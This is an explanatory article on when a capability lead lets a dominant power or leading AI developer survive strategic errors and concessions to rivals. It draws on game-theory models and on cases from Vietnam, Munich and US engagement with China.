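# Recoverable and irreversible strategic errors: how much a capability lead protects a dominant power or a leading AI developer

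## What makes a strategic error recoverable, and why would a lead matter?

A strategic error is a decision that leaves a state, company or other competitor in a worse position against its rivals than it needed to be. Scholars of international politics have long held that the strong survive such errors more easily than the weak. A great power can sign a bad treaty or lose a distant war and still be a great power ten years later, while a small state that makes the same mistake may lose its independence. How far this holds affects how much a leading power can risk when it bargains with a rival. The same question now comes up in artificial intelligence, where a few American companies build the most advanced systems and people in government and industry disagree about whether whoever is ahead could risk slowing down or making a deal that the other side might break.

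### One concession, two outcomes

In October 1972 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and Le Duc Tho, North Vietnam's negotiator, settled the main terms of a peace agreement in four days of talks in Paris. American forces would leave South Vietnam within 60 days of signing, American prisoners would go home, and the fighting would stop with each army where it stood. The last term was a large concession because it left North Vietnamese soldiers inside South Vietnam, between 140,000 and 300,000 of them by the estimate in the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on these months.

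South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, refused the terms. Nixon and Kissinger promised him that the United States would respond with massive airpower to any violation that threatened his country's survival, and later warned him that it would sign without him. When the talks with North Vietnam stalled as well, Nixon ordered eleven days of heavy bombing in December. During the campaign, John Negroponte, then a Kissinger aide, remarked that "we are bombing them to force them to accept our concessions." The agreement signed on 27 January 1973 was essentially the October text.

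North Vietnam soon broke the Paris agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Attempting To Implement the Accords, February 1973–December 1973* reports that it moved over 300 tanks, about 300 artillery pieces and thousands more troops south. The American bombers did not return to Vietnam, and Saigon fell on 29 and 30 April 1975. The Miller Center's *The Fall of Saigon* traces this outcome back to the agreement.

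South Vietnam ceased to exist, but the United States could absorb the consequences of the concession. It lost an ally and a good deal of credibility, yet it remained a superpower, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, dissolved sixteen years later. The concession may not have been a mistake at all, since Nixon was about to face a newly elected Congress that opposed the war.

### The terms

A *capability lead* is how far one actor, the *leader*, is ahead of its nearest rival, the *laggard*. It is stated in a named unit, such as months, computing power or military strength, because an actor can lead in one and trail in another. In late 1972, for example, the United States was far ahead of North Vietnam in the air but had far fewer soldiers on the ground in the South. *Preponderance* is a lead so large that no single rival could defeat the leader in the contest at issue.

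*Accommodation* is a concession to a rival made to gain cooperation, time or peace. *Exploitation* occurs when the rival takes the benefit and gives nothing back. The Paris agreement is a case of partial exploitation, because North Vietnam did return the American prisoners. Game theorists have directly studied when a leader can withstand being exploited.

An error is *recoverable* if the actor can make up the loss before the contest ends. It is *irreversible* if the actor cannot regain its earlier position even with all the resources it could commit. The *margin for error* is the largest loss an actor can take and still recover.

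A country or company can recover from a loss without regaining what it lost. The United States never regained South Vietnam as an ally, but it recovered its position in the contest with the Soviet Union, which it cared about more. South Vietnam had no other contest in which to recover. So anyone who calls an error recoverable has to specify for whom and in which contest.

### Cost, recovery and time

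How much harm an error does, whether the actor can regain what it lost, and whether it has time to do so are separate questions. Vietnam did the United States great harm but was still recoverable in the sense just given. An error can also look minor when an actor makes it and prove permanent. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro discusses small hostile states that acquire nuclear weapons in *Unrest Assured* (2011). A handful of warheads barely changes the overall military balance, but in his account the stronger power's loss of leverage is all but irreversible, because the regime that holds them becomes nearly immune to attempts to coerce or overthrow it.

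Whether an error is recoverable depends on the speed of the contest as well as the size of the mistake. A state that needs six years to rebuild its forces has suffered an irreversible loss if war comes in the third year. The loss is also irreversible if a rival uses that time to gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that others can no longer catch up or resist.

### Waltz on margins of safety

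The best-known argument that a lead protects against error comes from Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, a school that explains states' behavior by how power is distributed among them when there is no government above them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that stronger states have wider margins of safety in dealing with weaker ones. Strong states can be inattentive, fail to learn, and repeat a mistake, whereas one flawed policy or badly timed move may be fatal to a weak state.

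He gave two reasons. First, few of the threats that a strong state faces could damage it gravely, even if a rival carried them out. Second, as a result, a strong state can wait until it is clear whether a rival's move is really hostile, without fearing that it will then be too late to act effectively.

This is a modest claim about survival. Waltz also held that greater power gives a state more options but leaves the results uncertain, so his argument does not imply that strong states usually get what they want. The second reason also depends on a condition, since waiting is safe only where threats develop more slowly than the leader can respond. That was a fair assumption about rival armies and economies, which take years to build, but it needs a separate defence for any contest that moves faster.

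### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that a concession immediately makes a rival 20% stronger. A leader that was four times as strong as the rival is now 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3, times as strong. If the leader then grows fast enough to raise this ratio by 3% a year, the ratio returns to 4 in ln 1.2 ÷ ln 1.03, or about six, years. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats strength as a single number, which it never is.

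A leader only 1.1 times as strong as its rival would fall behind after the same concession, because the ratio would drop to 1.1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.92.

| | Lead of 4 to 1 | Lead of 1.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio after the concession | 3.3 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |
| Leader grows 3% a year faster: time to regain the old ratio | about 6 years | about 6 years |
| Time spent behind the rival in that case | none | about 3 years |
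| Rival grows 3% a year faster | never regains the old ratio; level after about 41 years | never regains the old ratio; stays behind |

Recovery time depends only on how much the rival gained and on the difference in growth rates, so both leaders need six years despite the difference in their leads. The large lead protects the first leader in the meantime, which stays far ahead throughout. The second leader is weaker than its rival for three years, and the rival could do something decisive in that time.

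Whether a leader can recover from a concession also depends on growth rates. If the rival grows faster, neither leader ever regains its old ratio, but the stronger one stays ahead for decades. It would have lost its lead after about 47 years anyway, and the concession brings that forward by six years. If the concession also raises the rival's growth rate, for instance by handing over a manufacturing technique, the loss widens every year and the six-year estimate no longer applies.

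### Why a wide margin invites errors

In a 1988 article, Waltz wrote that states run risks if they have either too little power or too much. He developed the point about too much power after the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that unchecked power is easily misused because a state that faces no serious threat no longer has to discipline its own policy, and domestic impulses take over. His example was Bosnia, where the United States failed to respond to genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole made it an issue in the coming presidential election.

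Waltz expected the damage to build up in two ways. First, dominant powers take on too many tasks beyond their borders, which weakens them in the long run. He cited Ted Robert Gurr, who studied 336 political systems and concluded, like the historian of empires Robert Wesson, that imperial decay comes mainly from the misuse of power. Second, even if a dominant power behaves with restraint, weaker states worry about what it will do later, so they arm or ally against it. He thought Washington was speeding this up by expanding NATO, which alienated Russia, and by lecturing China's leaders on how to run their country. He wrote that only an overwhelmingly powerful country could withstand the consequences of such policies, and that even such a country would be foolish to pursue them.

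That remark combines his earlier claim that the margin is real with his later warning that having it tempts the leader to use it up. His evidence is uneven, though. NATO expansion is a weak example of misuse because it is still disputed whether it was an error at all. Waltz also acknowledged that his theory predicts that a balance of power will return, but not when. This is a serious gap for judging whether an error is recoverable, since a leader with forty years to recover is in a very different position from one with five. His more useful observation was about China, whose economy he thought could keep growing at 7 to 9% a year for another decade or more, doubling every eight to ten years. A leader facing a rival like that is in the bottom row of the table.

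Monteiro examined a different part of the problem, whether preponderance at least keeps the leader out of wars. William Wohlforth had argued in 1999 that it does. No major power could hope to win a contest with the United States, so none would start one, and smaller states would side with Washington because opposing it would do them too much harm. Monteiro agreed that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one, but he disagreed about the smaller states.

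Monteiro argues that some small states have quarrels with the dominant power's allies, little to gain from the existing order, and no other great power to protect them, as they could have found in earlier eras. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "We don't have a patron anymore." Such a state cannot be sure that the dominant power will stay restrained, so it tries to arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons, and the dominant power wants to stop it. The small state may well choose to fight, because giving way would leave it exposed for certain, while fighting would only probably end in defeat. In Monteiro's account, the dominant power could avoid these wars by pulling back from the world, but there would then be more wars among everyone else.

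Monteiro supported this with a count of the years great powers spent at war. They spent 18% of their years at war from 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers, and 16% from 1946 to 1989, when there were two. The United States, the only great power from 1990 to 2011, spent 59% of those years at war. But that last figure covers one country over 22 years, and 11 of its 13 years at war came in a single stretch after the attacks of September 2001, when the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq overlapped. Monteiro himself said the period was too short to test his theory. Preponderance did not bring the United States peace, but these figures are not enough to establish that it caused the wars.

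None of those wars threatened the country's survival, which is the more important point for the margin for error. Monteiro allowed that frequent conflict might have only a marginal effect on a dominant power's position, which is close to Waltz's 1979 claim. On this evidence, a large lead reduces the damage from each error but does little to reduce the number of errors. Some of the errors also have permanent results, because a war against one small state gives others a reason to seek nuclear weapons. Monteiro concluded that "unparalleled relative power requires unequaled self-restraint."

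### The contest in AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, able to write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers make them by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, which takes months and many thousands of specialised chips. Access to *compute*, the computing power available to train and run these models, is one of the main limits on who can compete. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their main Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Countries and companies are in separate races, and a company can be well placed in only one of them. People disagree about the size of the leads, partly because they state them in different units. A lead in compute is a ratio, like the 4 to 1 above. A lead of six months means that the laggard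 can do today what the leader could do six months ago. A country with several times its rival's compute may still be only months ahead.

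## When can a stronger power afford to be exploited?

A state that makes a concession cannot be sure that its rival will return it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so even states that all want peace can end up arming against each other.

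### What the cost of exploitation changes

When two states each choose whether to cooperate, there are four possible outcomes. Jervis found that a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan considered three of them. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum left out the outcome in which neither built, and Jervis thought this strongly biased the analysis.

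Game theorists classify such situations by how each side ranks the outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side ranks exploiting the other first, mutual cooperation second, mutual refusal to cooperate third, and being exploited last. If the two meet only once, both refuse, because refusing is better for each of them whatever the other does. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to keep meeting. Jervis argued that it becomes more likely as the gains from mutual cooperation and the harm from mutual hostility grow, and as the exploiter gains less and the victim loses less from exploitation. He put most weight on the victim's loss, because he thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly.

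If being exploited would do a state little harm, it has what Jervis called "a margin of time and error" and can wait, as Waltz also said of strong states. It does not need to match a rival's arms in peacetime, because it can mobilise shortly before a war or even after one has begun. Jervis added that a secure state with few arms and a passive foreign policy frightens others less, so they are more willing to cooperate. After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain could ignore small wars on the Continent and wait until an aggressor's aims were clear before stopping it. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs.

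Jervis was more doubtful about security that comes from being stronger than everyone else. Such a state can use its safety to exploit others, and it loses little if cooperation collapses. Its neighbours know this and arm themselves. So a large lead makes it less risky for the leader to take the first step toward cooperation, but it also gives the rival a reason to distrust that step.

Governments also disagree internally about how safe they are. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in developing it. Supporters replied: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

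### How likely must the rival be to reciprocate?

A simple calculation makes Jervis's point more exact. Suppose that a leader gains *b* if the rival returns a concession and loses *L* if the rival exploits it. Refusing to concede leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. If the rival reciprocates with probability *q*, the concession is worth on average

*q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *L*.

This is above zero when *q* is greater than *L* ÷ (*L* + *b*).

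Suppose, using invented figures, that *b* is 4. A secure leader that risks only the concession itself, with *L* = 1, should concede if *q* is above 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. It can therefore concede even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. Near parity, the same concession might also add a 10% chance of losing a contest worth 100. That would add 10 to the loss, making *L* 11 and raising the required *q* to above 11 ÷ 15, or 0.73.

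| Added chance of losing the contest | *L* | *q* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.73 |
| 25% | 26 | 0.87 |

The concession and its reward are the same in every row, and only the leader's position changes. An added risk of 1% doubles the loss.

Refusing may also harm the leader, for example by starting an arms race. If the loss from refusing is *d*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *d*) ÷ (*L* + *b*). With *d* = 2, the leader near parity needs *q* above 0.60 instead of 0.73. The secure leader should concede even if it is certain that the rival will cheat, because it loses 1 if it is cheated and 2 if it refuses.

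Jervis, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, also recommended breaking one large deal into a series of small ones. Each side can then check what the other has done before continuing, and neither gains much from a single betrayal. Suppose the leader near parity splits its concession into ten equal parts, and the gains and losses shrink in proportion. The first part risks 1.1 instead of 11. If the rival's response reliably showed whether it would honour the other nine, the leader would be risking 1.1 for a chance at the full gain of 4, and the threshold would drop to 1.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 0.22. Small steps would then give a leader near parity almost as much freedom as a secure leader has.

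### What a rival's response reveals

A rival planning to cheat on something large has good reason to behave well over something small. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied when a state's actions can show that it is trustworthy. In his model, neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. He proved that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do this through *costly signals*, actions that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to imitate.

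Suppose being trusted is worth 4 to a rival that wants lasting cooperation, but only 2 to a rival that means to cheat, which can cheat once before the other side retaliates. Both would give up 1 to be trusted, so a gesture that small doesn't distinguish them. Only the honest rival would give up 3, so a gesture of that size is strong evidence of honesty. Neither would give up 5. A useful gesture therefore requires a larger sacrifice than a cheat would make, but not one so large that an honest state would fear to make it.

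Seeing a rival return a larger concession can greatly increase a leader's trust. Suppose the leader thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or a cheat. If both kinds would return a small concession, seeing it returned leaves the probability of honesty at 0.5. If every honest rival but only one cheat in five would return a larger concession, seeing it returned raises that probability to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.73 for a leader near parity.

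But if cheating were worth 6 instead of 2, a cheat would accept a larger loss than an honest rival would in order to be trusted, and no gesture could tell them apart. This is more likely when the two sides are nearly equal, because one successful betrayal might then decide the contest. A large lead limits what a cheat can win, so it may make the rival's gestures more informative. A series of small concessions stops being safe once the next one would expose the leader to a far bigger loss than any it has tested the rival with, because a long record of good behaviour over small stakes is weak evidence in that case.

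Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested it in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. These experiments are useful evidence that people follow the model's reasoning, but weaker evidence about how large a gesture a government would risk, because the participants weren't risking their country's security.

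### When the rival is growing stronger

Testing a rival takes time, which leaves a leader with a shrinking lead in a weaker position. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modelled this problem with Britain in the 1930s in mind. In the model, a declining state doesn't know how much a rising state wants. It would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight early because it gets weaker every year. Standing firm early means fighting from a stronger position but raises the chance of an unnecessary war.

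Powell showed that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Making these concessions gives it a chance to learn what the rival wants. So a series of concessions that ends in war does not prove that the policy was foolish at the start.

Suppose that waiting another year would reveal the rival's aims but lower the declining state's chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points. In a contest worth 100, the delay would reduce the state's expected payoff by 10 if war has to come anyway. An unnecessary war would reduce it by 30. Ignoring whatever it concedes in the meantime, the state should wait as long as it thinks the chance that the rival's aims are unlimited is below 75%. If its chance of winning fell by 30 points a year, that threshold would drop to 50%.

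Concessions stop being safe in this setting when the evidence that the rival has unlimited aims becomes too strong, or when another delay would weaken the leader too much. A rival with unlimited aims will try to hide them until then. A leader whose lead is steady or growing has a much easier problem, because waiting does not weaken it.

### When the concession itself shifts the balance

In Powell's problem, the rival would grow stronger whether or not anyone conceded. But some concessions themselves make the rival stronger. Territory, for instance, provides soldiers, taxes and defensible ground. In a conference draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) asked whether states can bargain peacefully over such things.

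In his basic model, two states share a territory. In each round, one of them announces a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. War harms both and eliminates one of them, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. Both sides know all this, as well as each other's aims.

Fearon proved that war does not occur if neither state likes gambling for its own sake, the states can divide the territory as finely as they wish, and small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning. Instead, one state uses salami tactics, taking territory through a series of demands, each too small for its opponent to find worth fighting over.

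In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Each slice is then *c* × (1 − *δ*)² of the whole, where *c* is what war would cost the conceding state and *δ* is how much it values the next round compared with this one. If war costs as much as one round's income from the entire territory (*c* = 1) and *δ* = 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory. A state that starts with half has nothing left after 50 rounds, even though each concession was sensible at the time. If territory had no effect on military strength, the same state would give up 10% once and nothing more.

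The outcome depends heavily on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. Fearon says that *defence dominates* when gaining or losing some territory changes those odds only a little. Concessions then stop on their own. If the odds are half as sensitive to territory as in the example above, the demands end once the state making them holds 70% of the territory. Under these conditions, a much smaller state can be the one demanding more, because it is stronger in war than its holdings suggest. A larger power that concedes territory to it loses part of its lead and then reaches a stable balance.

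When *offence dominates*, a small gain in territory changes the odds a lot and makes the next gain easier. There is still a division of territory at which demands would stop, but the slightest move away from it starts a slide towards the elimination, or near-elimination, of the side that is now behind. A leader well clear of that tipping point can give up some territory by mistake and still be the side that gains in later rounds, but the same mistake can put a leader that is only just clear of it on the losing side for good.

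Fearon found a different danger when a small concession would suddenly make a rival much stronger. He gives the Golan Heights as a possible example, and a river or mountain range could have the same effect. A state may then prefer to fight at once, even though both sides would be better off if it made a modest concession and the rival kept a promise to stop there. The rival would have every reason to break that promise once it was stronger. This is a *commitment problem*, in which an actor that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. The same thing can happen if the two sides can't divide the disputed object into small enough pieces.

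Fearon's proof covers a contest with no uncertainty, in which each state's strength comes entirely from its share of what the two are dividing. Real leaders have other sources of growth, which can replace what a small concession gives away. They also misjudge which concessions would cause a jump in the rival's strength.

### When other rivals are watching

Most leaders have more than one rival, and a common objection to conceding to one is that the others will take it as weakness. Economists studied this argument using the example of a chain store that has branches in many towns and threatens a price war against any newcomer. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that if possible competitors don't know whether the store is willing to fight, even a store that would rather avoid price wars may do well to fight the first newcomer. Giving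 in would reveal its reluctance, and the other competitors would move in.

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, accepted this reasoning but added that fighting uses up resources. In his model, a central power faces two challengers, one after the other. They don't know whether it is weak or strong, meaning able to win what is at stake by fighting. Even a strong power wins less in a second fight, because the first has depleted its resources.

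Suppose the stake in each dispute is 3, each side loses 1 if they fight, and the challengers believe the power is 80% likely to be strong. If the power fights the first challenger, it can take only half the stake from the second. A weak power would always give way to the second challenger, since there are no later challengers to deter. The second challenger compares resisting with giving way, which would mean losing 3.

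| The power's response to the first challenger | Second challenger's loss if it gives way | Its average loss if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 3 | 2 |
| Concedes | 3 | 3.2 |

If the power has already fought the first challenger, the second does better by resisting. This holds even if the power is certain to be strong, because the second challenger would then lose only 2.5 by resisting. If the power has conceded to the first challenger and saved its resources, the second gives way. Even a strong power does better by conceding, since it gets 3 from the second challenger without a fight, while fighting both would leave it with 2.5. Conceding therefore does not show that a power is weak.

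Treisman proved that for some combinations of stakes, costs and reputation, conceding to the first challenger deters the second and fighting does not. He used Spain under Philip IV to illustrate how fighting for reputation in one place can weaken a power in another. Spain's campaigns in Italy drew money away from its forces in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. Treisman contrasted this with Britain's concessions to the United States around 1900, but he did not claim that either case tested his theory. He also cited other scholars' work that had found only sketchy evidence that avoiding a fight gives states a reputation for weakness.

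Treisman's result offers only limited reassurance to a dominant power. Conceding carries no stigma only because fighting would seriously weaken the power. If a first fight did not weaken it at all, a strong power would have no reason to concede, except in a borderline case, and conceding would again look like weakness. The leader best able to absorb the direct loss may therefore damage its reputation most by accepting it. Treisman thought few states are ever that strong, and noted that even the United States claimed only to be able to fight two wars at once.

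Being stronger than each rival individually does not settle whether a power can safely concede, because it may have to face several in turn. Conceding helps only if the challenger's immediate demand is limited. Treisman allows that giving way may help a state last longer even against a challenger that eventually wants everything, provided it asks for a little at a time, because the state keeps its forces free to deter others. If the challenger means to destroy the state in a single round, conceding is never rational.

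## What happened when dominant powers made concessions to rivals?

A government deciding whether to make a concession rarely knows for certain how strong it is or how much its rival wants. Britain faced this uncertainty with the United States between 1895 and 1903 and with Germany in the 1930s, and the United States faced it with China from the 1990s. Only the United States was clearly the dominant power of its day when it made concessions, though Britain is often described that way in both of its cases.

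| Conceding power and rival | Economy, conceding power to rival | Military strength, conceding power to rival |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, 1900 | 0.6 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 in warship tonnage |
| Britain and Germany, 1935–38 | 0.9 to 1 | at least 2.9 to 1 in warship tonnage, but far behind on land |
| United States and China, 2001 | 8 to 1 | more than 10 to 1 in military spending |

The British economic ratios use Angus Maddison's estimates of historical output, and the tonnage for 1900 comes from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The ratios for China use World Bank figures at market exchange rates and estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In both British cases, Britain had a large lead at sea, but its rival already had the bigger economy.

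### Britain and the United States, 1895–1903

In 1895 Britain and Venezuela disagreed about the border of British Guiana, and the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration. It claimed a right to intervene under the Monroe Doctrine, its policy of opposing European expansion in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. In December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to fund an American commission to decide the border, and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. Within weeks the British Cabinet decided to accept arbitration.

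Britain lost little land, since the arbitrators awarded it most of the disputed territory in 1899. Its larger concession was accepting that the United States had a say in the dispute, and it soon made more. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America, which left the United States free to build and fortify one alone. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border voted with the Americans against the two Canadians. Over the next few years Britain withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the region.

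Britain could not have reversed this loss in the Americas. Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, wrote in 1901 that the Americans could afford to build a fleet as large as Britain's and then a larger one. But Britain faced a more dangerous rival closer to home in Germany, which more than tripled its warship tonnage between 1900 and 1910. Good relations with Washington let Britain concentrate its fleet in European waters, and the United States joined the war against Germany in 1917. Britain as a whole could therefore withstand the loss, though Canada bore part of it.

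Scholars disagree about why the concessions turned out so well. Kori Schake's *Safe Passage* (2017) attributes much of the outcome to a sense in both countries that they had become politically alike. If she is right, the same concessions to a less similar rival might have ended badly. Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) describes how British departments measured the country's power in different ways and adjusted piecemeal, which makes it seem less likely that the outcome came from a good strategy. Britain's lead at sea still mattered, because it let Britain give up the Caribbean without putting the British Isles at risk.

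### Britain and Germany in the 1930s

The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and forbidden an air force. Hitler's government ignored these limits, and by 1938 Germany was spending about 17% of its national income on its armed forces, compared with about 8% in Britain. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a fleet 35% the size of its own. Britain did not resist when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, or when Germany annexed Austria two years later. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the border region that held Czechoslovakia's main fortifications. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands six months later.

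These concessions directly strengthened Germany, much as gaining territory strengthens a state in Fearon's model. Hitler told the German parliament in April 1939 that the occupation had brought in more than 1,500 aircraft, over 2,000 guns and 469 tanks. Three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France in 1940 relied heavily on Czech-built tanks.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders made concessions to Hitler to delay a war they expected to have to fight eventually. In their account, these leaders understood the Nazi threat but thought the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. Many people have instead concluded that Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister from 1937, naively believed that concessions would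 satisfy Hitler.

The delay did help Britain's air defences. At the time of Munich, only a few of its fighter squadrons flew the new Hurricanes, and the first Spitfires had just arrived. A year later most squadrons had modern fighters, and radar stations covered the eastern and southern coasts. But Germany was rearming too, and the delay meant losing Czechoslovakia as an ally. As an invented example, suppose Germany starts with a strength of 100, Britain with 60 and Czechoslovakia with 20. Over the next year Britain adds 40, while Germany adds 30 and captures Czech equipment that adds another 10. Germany's lead over its opponents then grows from 20 to 40.

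| | Before the delay | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Britain alone, compared with Germany | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 | 100 ÷ 140 = 0.71 |
| Britain and any Czech forces, compared with Germany | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 | 100 ÷ 140 = 0.71 |

Britain's own position against Germany improved during the delay, but the countries opposing Germany became weaker overall. A government that looked only at its own rearmament would think the delay had worked.

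Other scholars, including Barros, Imlay and colleagues in *Correspondence* (2009), dispute Ripsman and Levy's reading. Christopher Layne argued in 2008 that Chamberlain was building up air power hoping to deter Germany, rather than preparing for a war he expected. *When states appease* (2014) gives more weight to domestic politics. Chamberlain and his party wanted to spend money at home, and appeasement let them reduce the danger from Germany without giving up those plans.

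If Ripsman and Levy are right, Britain in the later 1930s is a poor example of a dominant power that misused its lead, because its leaders thought they were behind. Britain survived thanks to the Channel, its navy and the air defences it had built in the meantime, but it needed the Soviet Union and the United States to defeat Germany, and it never regained its earlier standing. Czechoslovakia and France spent years under occupation.

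### The United States and China

During the Cold War, the United States helped build up China's science and industry as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The need for a counterweight disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the cooperation continued under a policy called engagement. In 2000 Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations, and in December 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade.

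China made most of the formal concessions. It cut its tariffs, while American tariffs on Chinese goods barely changed because they were already low. The United States gave up leverage. It had reviewed China's trading status every year and could have raised tariffs sharply, which made it risky for a company to build a factory in China to serve American customers, and permanent status removed most of that risk.

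Daron Acemoglu and other economists estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. The strategic loss is harder to measure. The American economy was 8 times the size of China's in 2001 and 1.3 times in 2021. Engagement can't explain all of that change, because China's economy had grown by close to 10% a year for two decades before it joined the WTO.

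Kurt Campbell, a former American diplomat, and Ely Ratner, a former adviser to Vice President Biden, argued in *The China Reckoning* (2018) that engagement had opened up neither China's politics nor its economy. They also thought people had been mistaken to expect American military power to restrain China. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) reports that the US Trade Representative stated in January 2018 that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO".

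Friedberg, who had by then moved from studying Edwardian Britain to China and had advised Vice President Cheney, made the fullest case that engagement failed in his book *Getting China Wrong* (2022), which he explained in *Aaron Friedberg on What the U.S. Got Wrong About China* (Barboza, 2022). American officials expected trade to give China a stake in the existing international order, push it towards a market economy and create a middle class that would demand political change. Friedberg thinks they misread the Communist Party, which was determined to keep its monopoly on power and found ways to benefit from engagement while preventing those changes. American officials also thought mainly about whether trade made both countries richer, while the party thought about which country gained more power.

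Friedberg nevertheless called engagement a gamble rather than a blunder. In *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*, a conversation with Lindsay, he mainly criticised officials for doing too little to check whether the policy was working. The United States had kept a favourable military balance in Asia as insurance, but it let that balance slip and came to depend on China for rare earth minerals and some electronic components, including parts for weapons. He thought the United States was now in "catch up mode". He rejected the idea that isolating China had been the only alternative in the 1990s, because the United States could have adjusted its policy as China's behaviour became clearer.

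Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, defends engagement on different grounds in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (2019). He argues that critics exaggerate what officials promised. Madeleine Albright, President Clinton's secretary of state, told senators in 1997 that political progress was "by no means inevitable". That year, Clinton named six areas for judging the policy: security partnerships, trade, arms control, cooperation against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds that China had become more supportive of international rules in all of them except human rights, which Washington had never made a high priority.

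Some of Johnston's evidence is mixed. Between 2014 and 2018, China lowered its barriers to trade in services in 8 of 22 sectors and raised them in 10, although most of the increases were small. Clinton also said in early 1997 that he thought change in China was "inevitable", and compared it to the fall of the Berlin Wall. Johnston takes him to mean that Chinese society would increasingly press for freedom, but listeners could easily have thought he was predicting democracy.

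Johnston also thinks that without engagement, the United States might have faced a poorer but more hostile China that armed heavily, put more pressure on Taiwan and helped North Korea and Iran obtain nuclear weapons. He considers this just as plausible as the critics' assumption that the United States would have started to contain China two decades earlier and would now be safer. J. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing, likewise wrote in *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018) that engagement had served American interests well.

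The calculation in the previous section shows why this counterfactual matters so much. Friedberg wrote that the odds of success were always extremely long. Suppose they were one in ten. If refusing to engage would have caused no loss, engagement was worth trying only if the gain from success would have been more than nine times the loss from failure. If refusing would have caused half the loss that failure did, the gain needed to be only four times the loss from failure. If refusing would have caused more than 90% of that loss, engagement was the better choice even with no gain from success.

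Johnston makes a good case that officials hedged their predictions and that critics have not shown containment would have gone better. But none of Clinton's six areas measured how strong China would become relative to the United States. China could have met all six standards and still become a far more dangerous rival, so progress in five of them does not answer Friedberg's main complaint.

The United States can recover part of what it lost. Its economy was back to about 1.6 times the size of China's by 2024, partly because of inflation and exchange rates. It can also find new suppliers, although that takes years. But it can't take back the manufacturing knowledge that Chinese firms acquired.

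### Larger comparisons

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, looked for every case since 1870 of what they call acute relative decline and found 18. They counted a case when a great power dropped at least one place in the ranking of great powers by economic output and stayed there for five years or more. They then examined whether the declining power retrenched, meaning that it reduced its commitments, cut its military spending or relied more on allies.

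The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their summary of the study, gives these results:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Declining powers that retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 |
| Retrenching powers that regained their rank | 6 of 15 |
| Other declining powers that regained their rank | 0 of 3 |
| War close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 of 18 |

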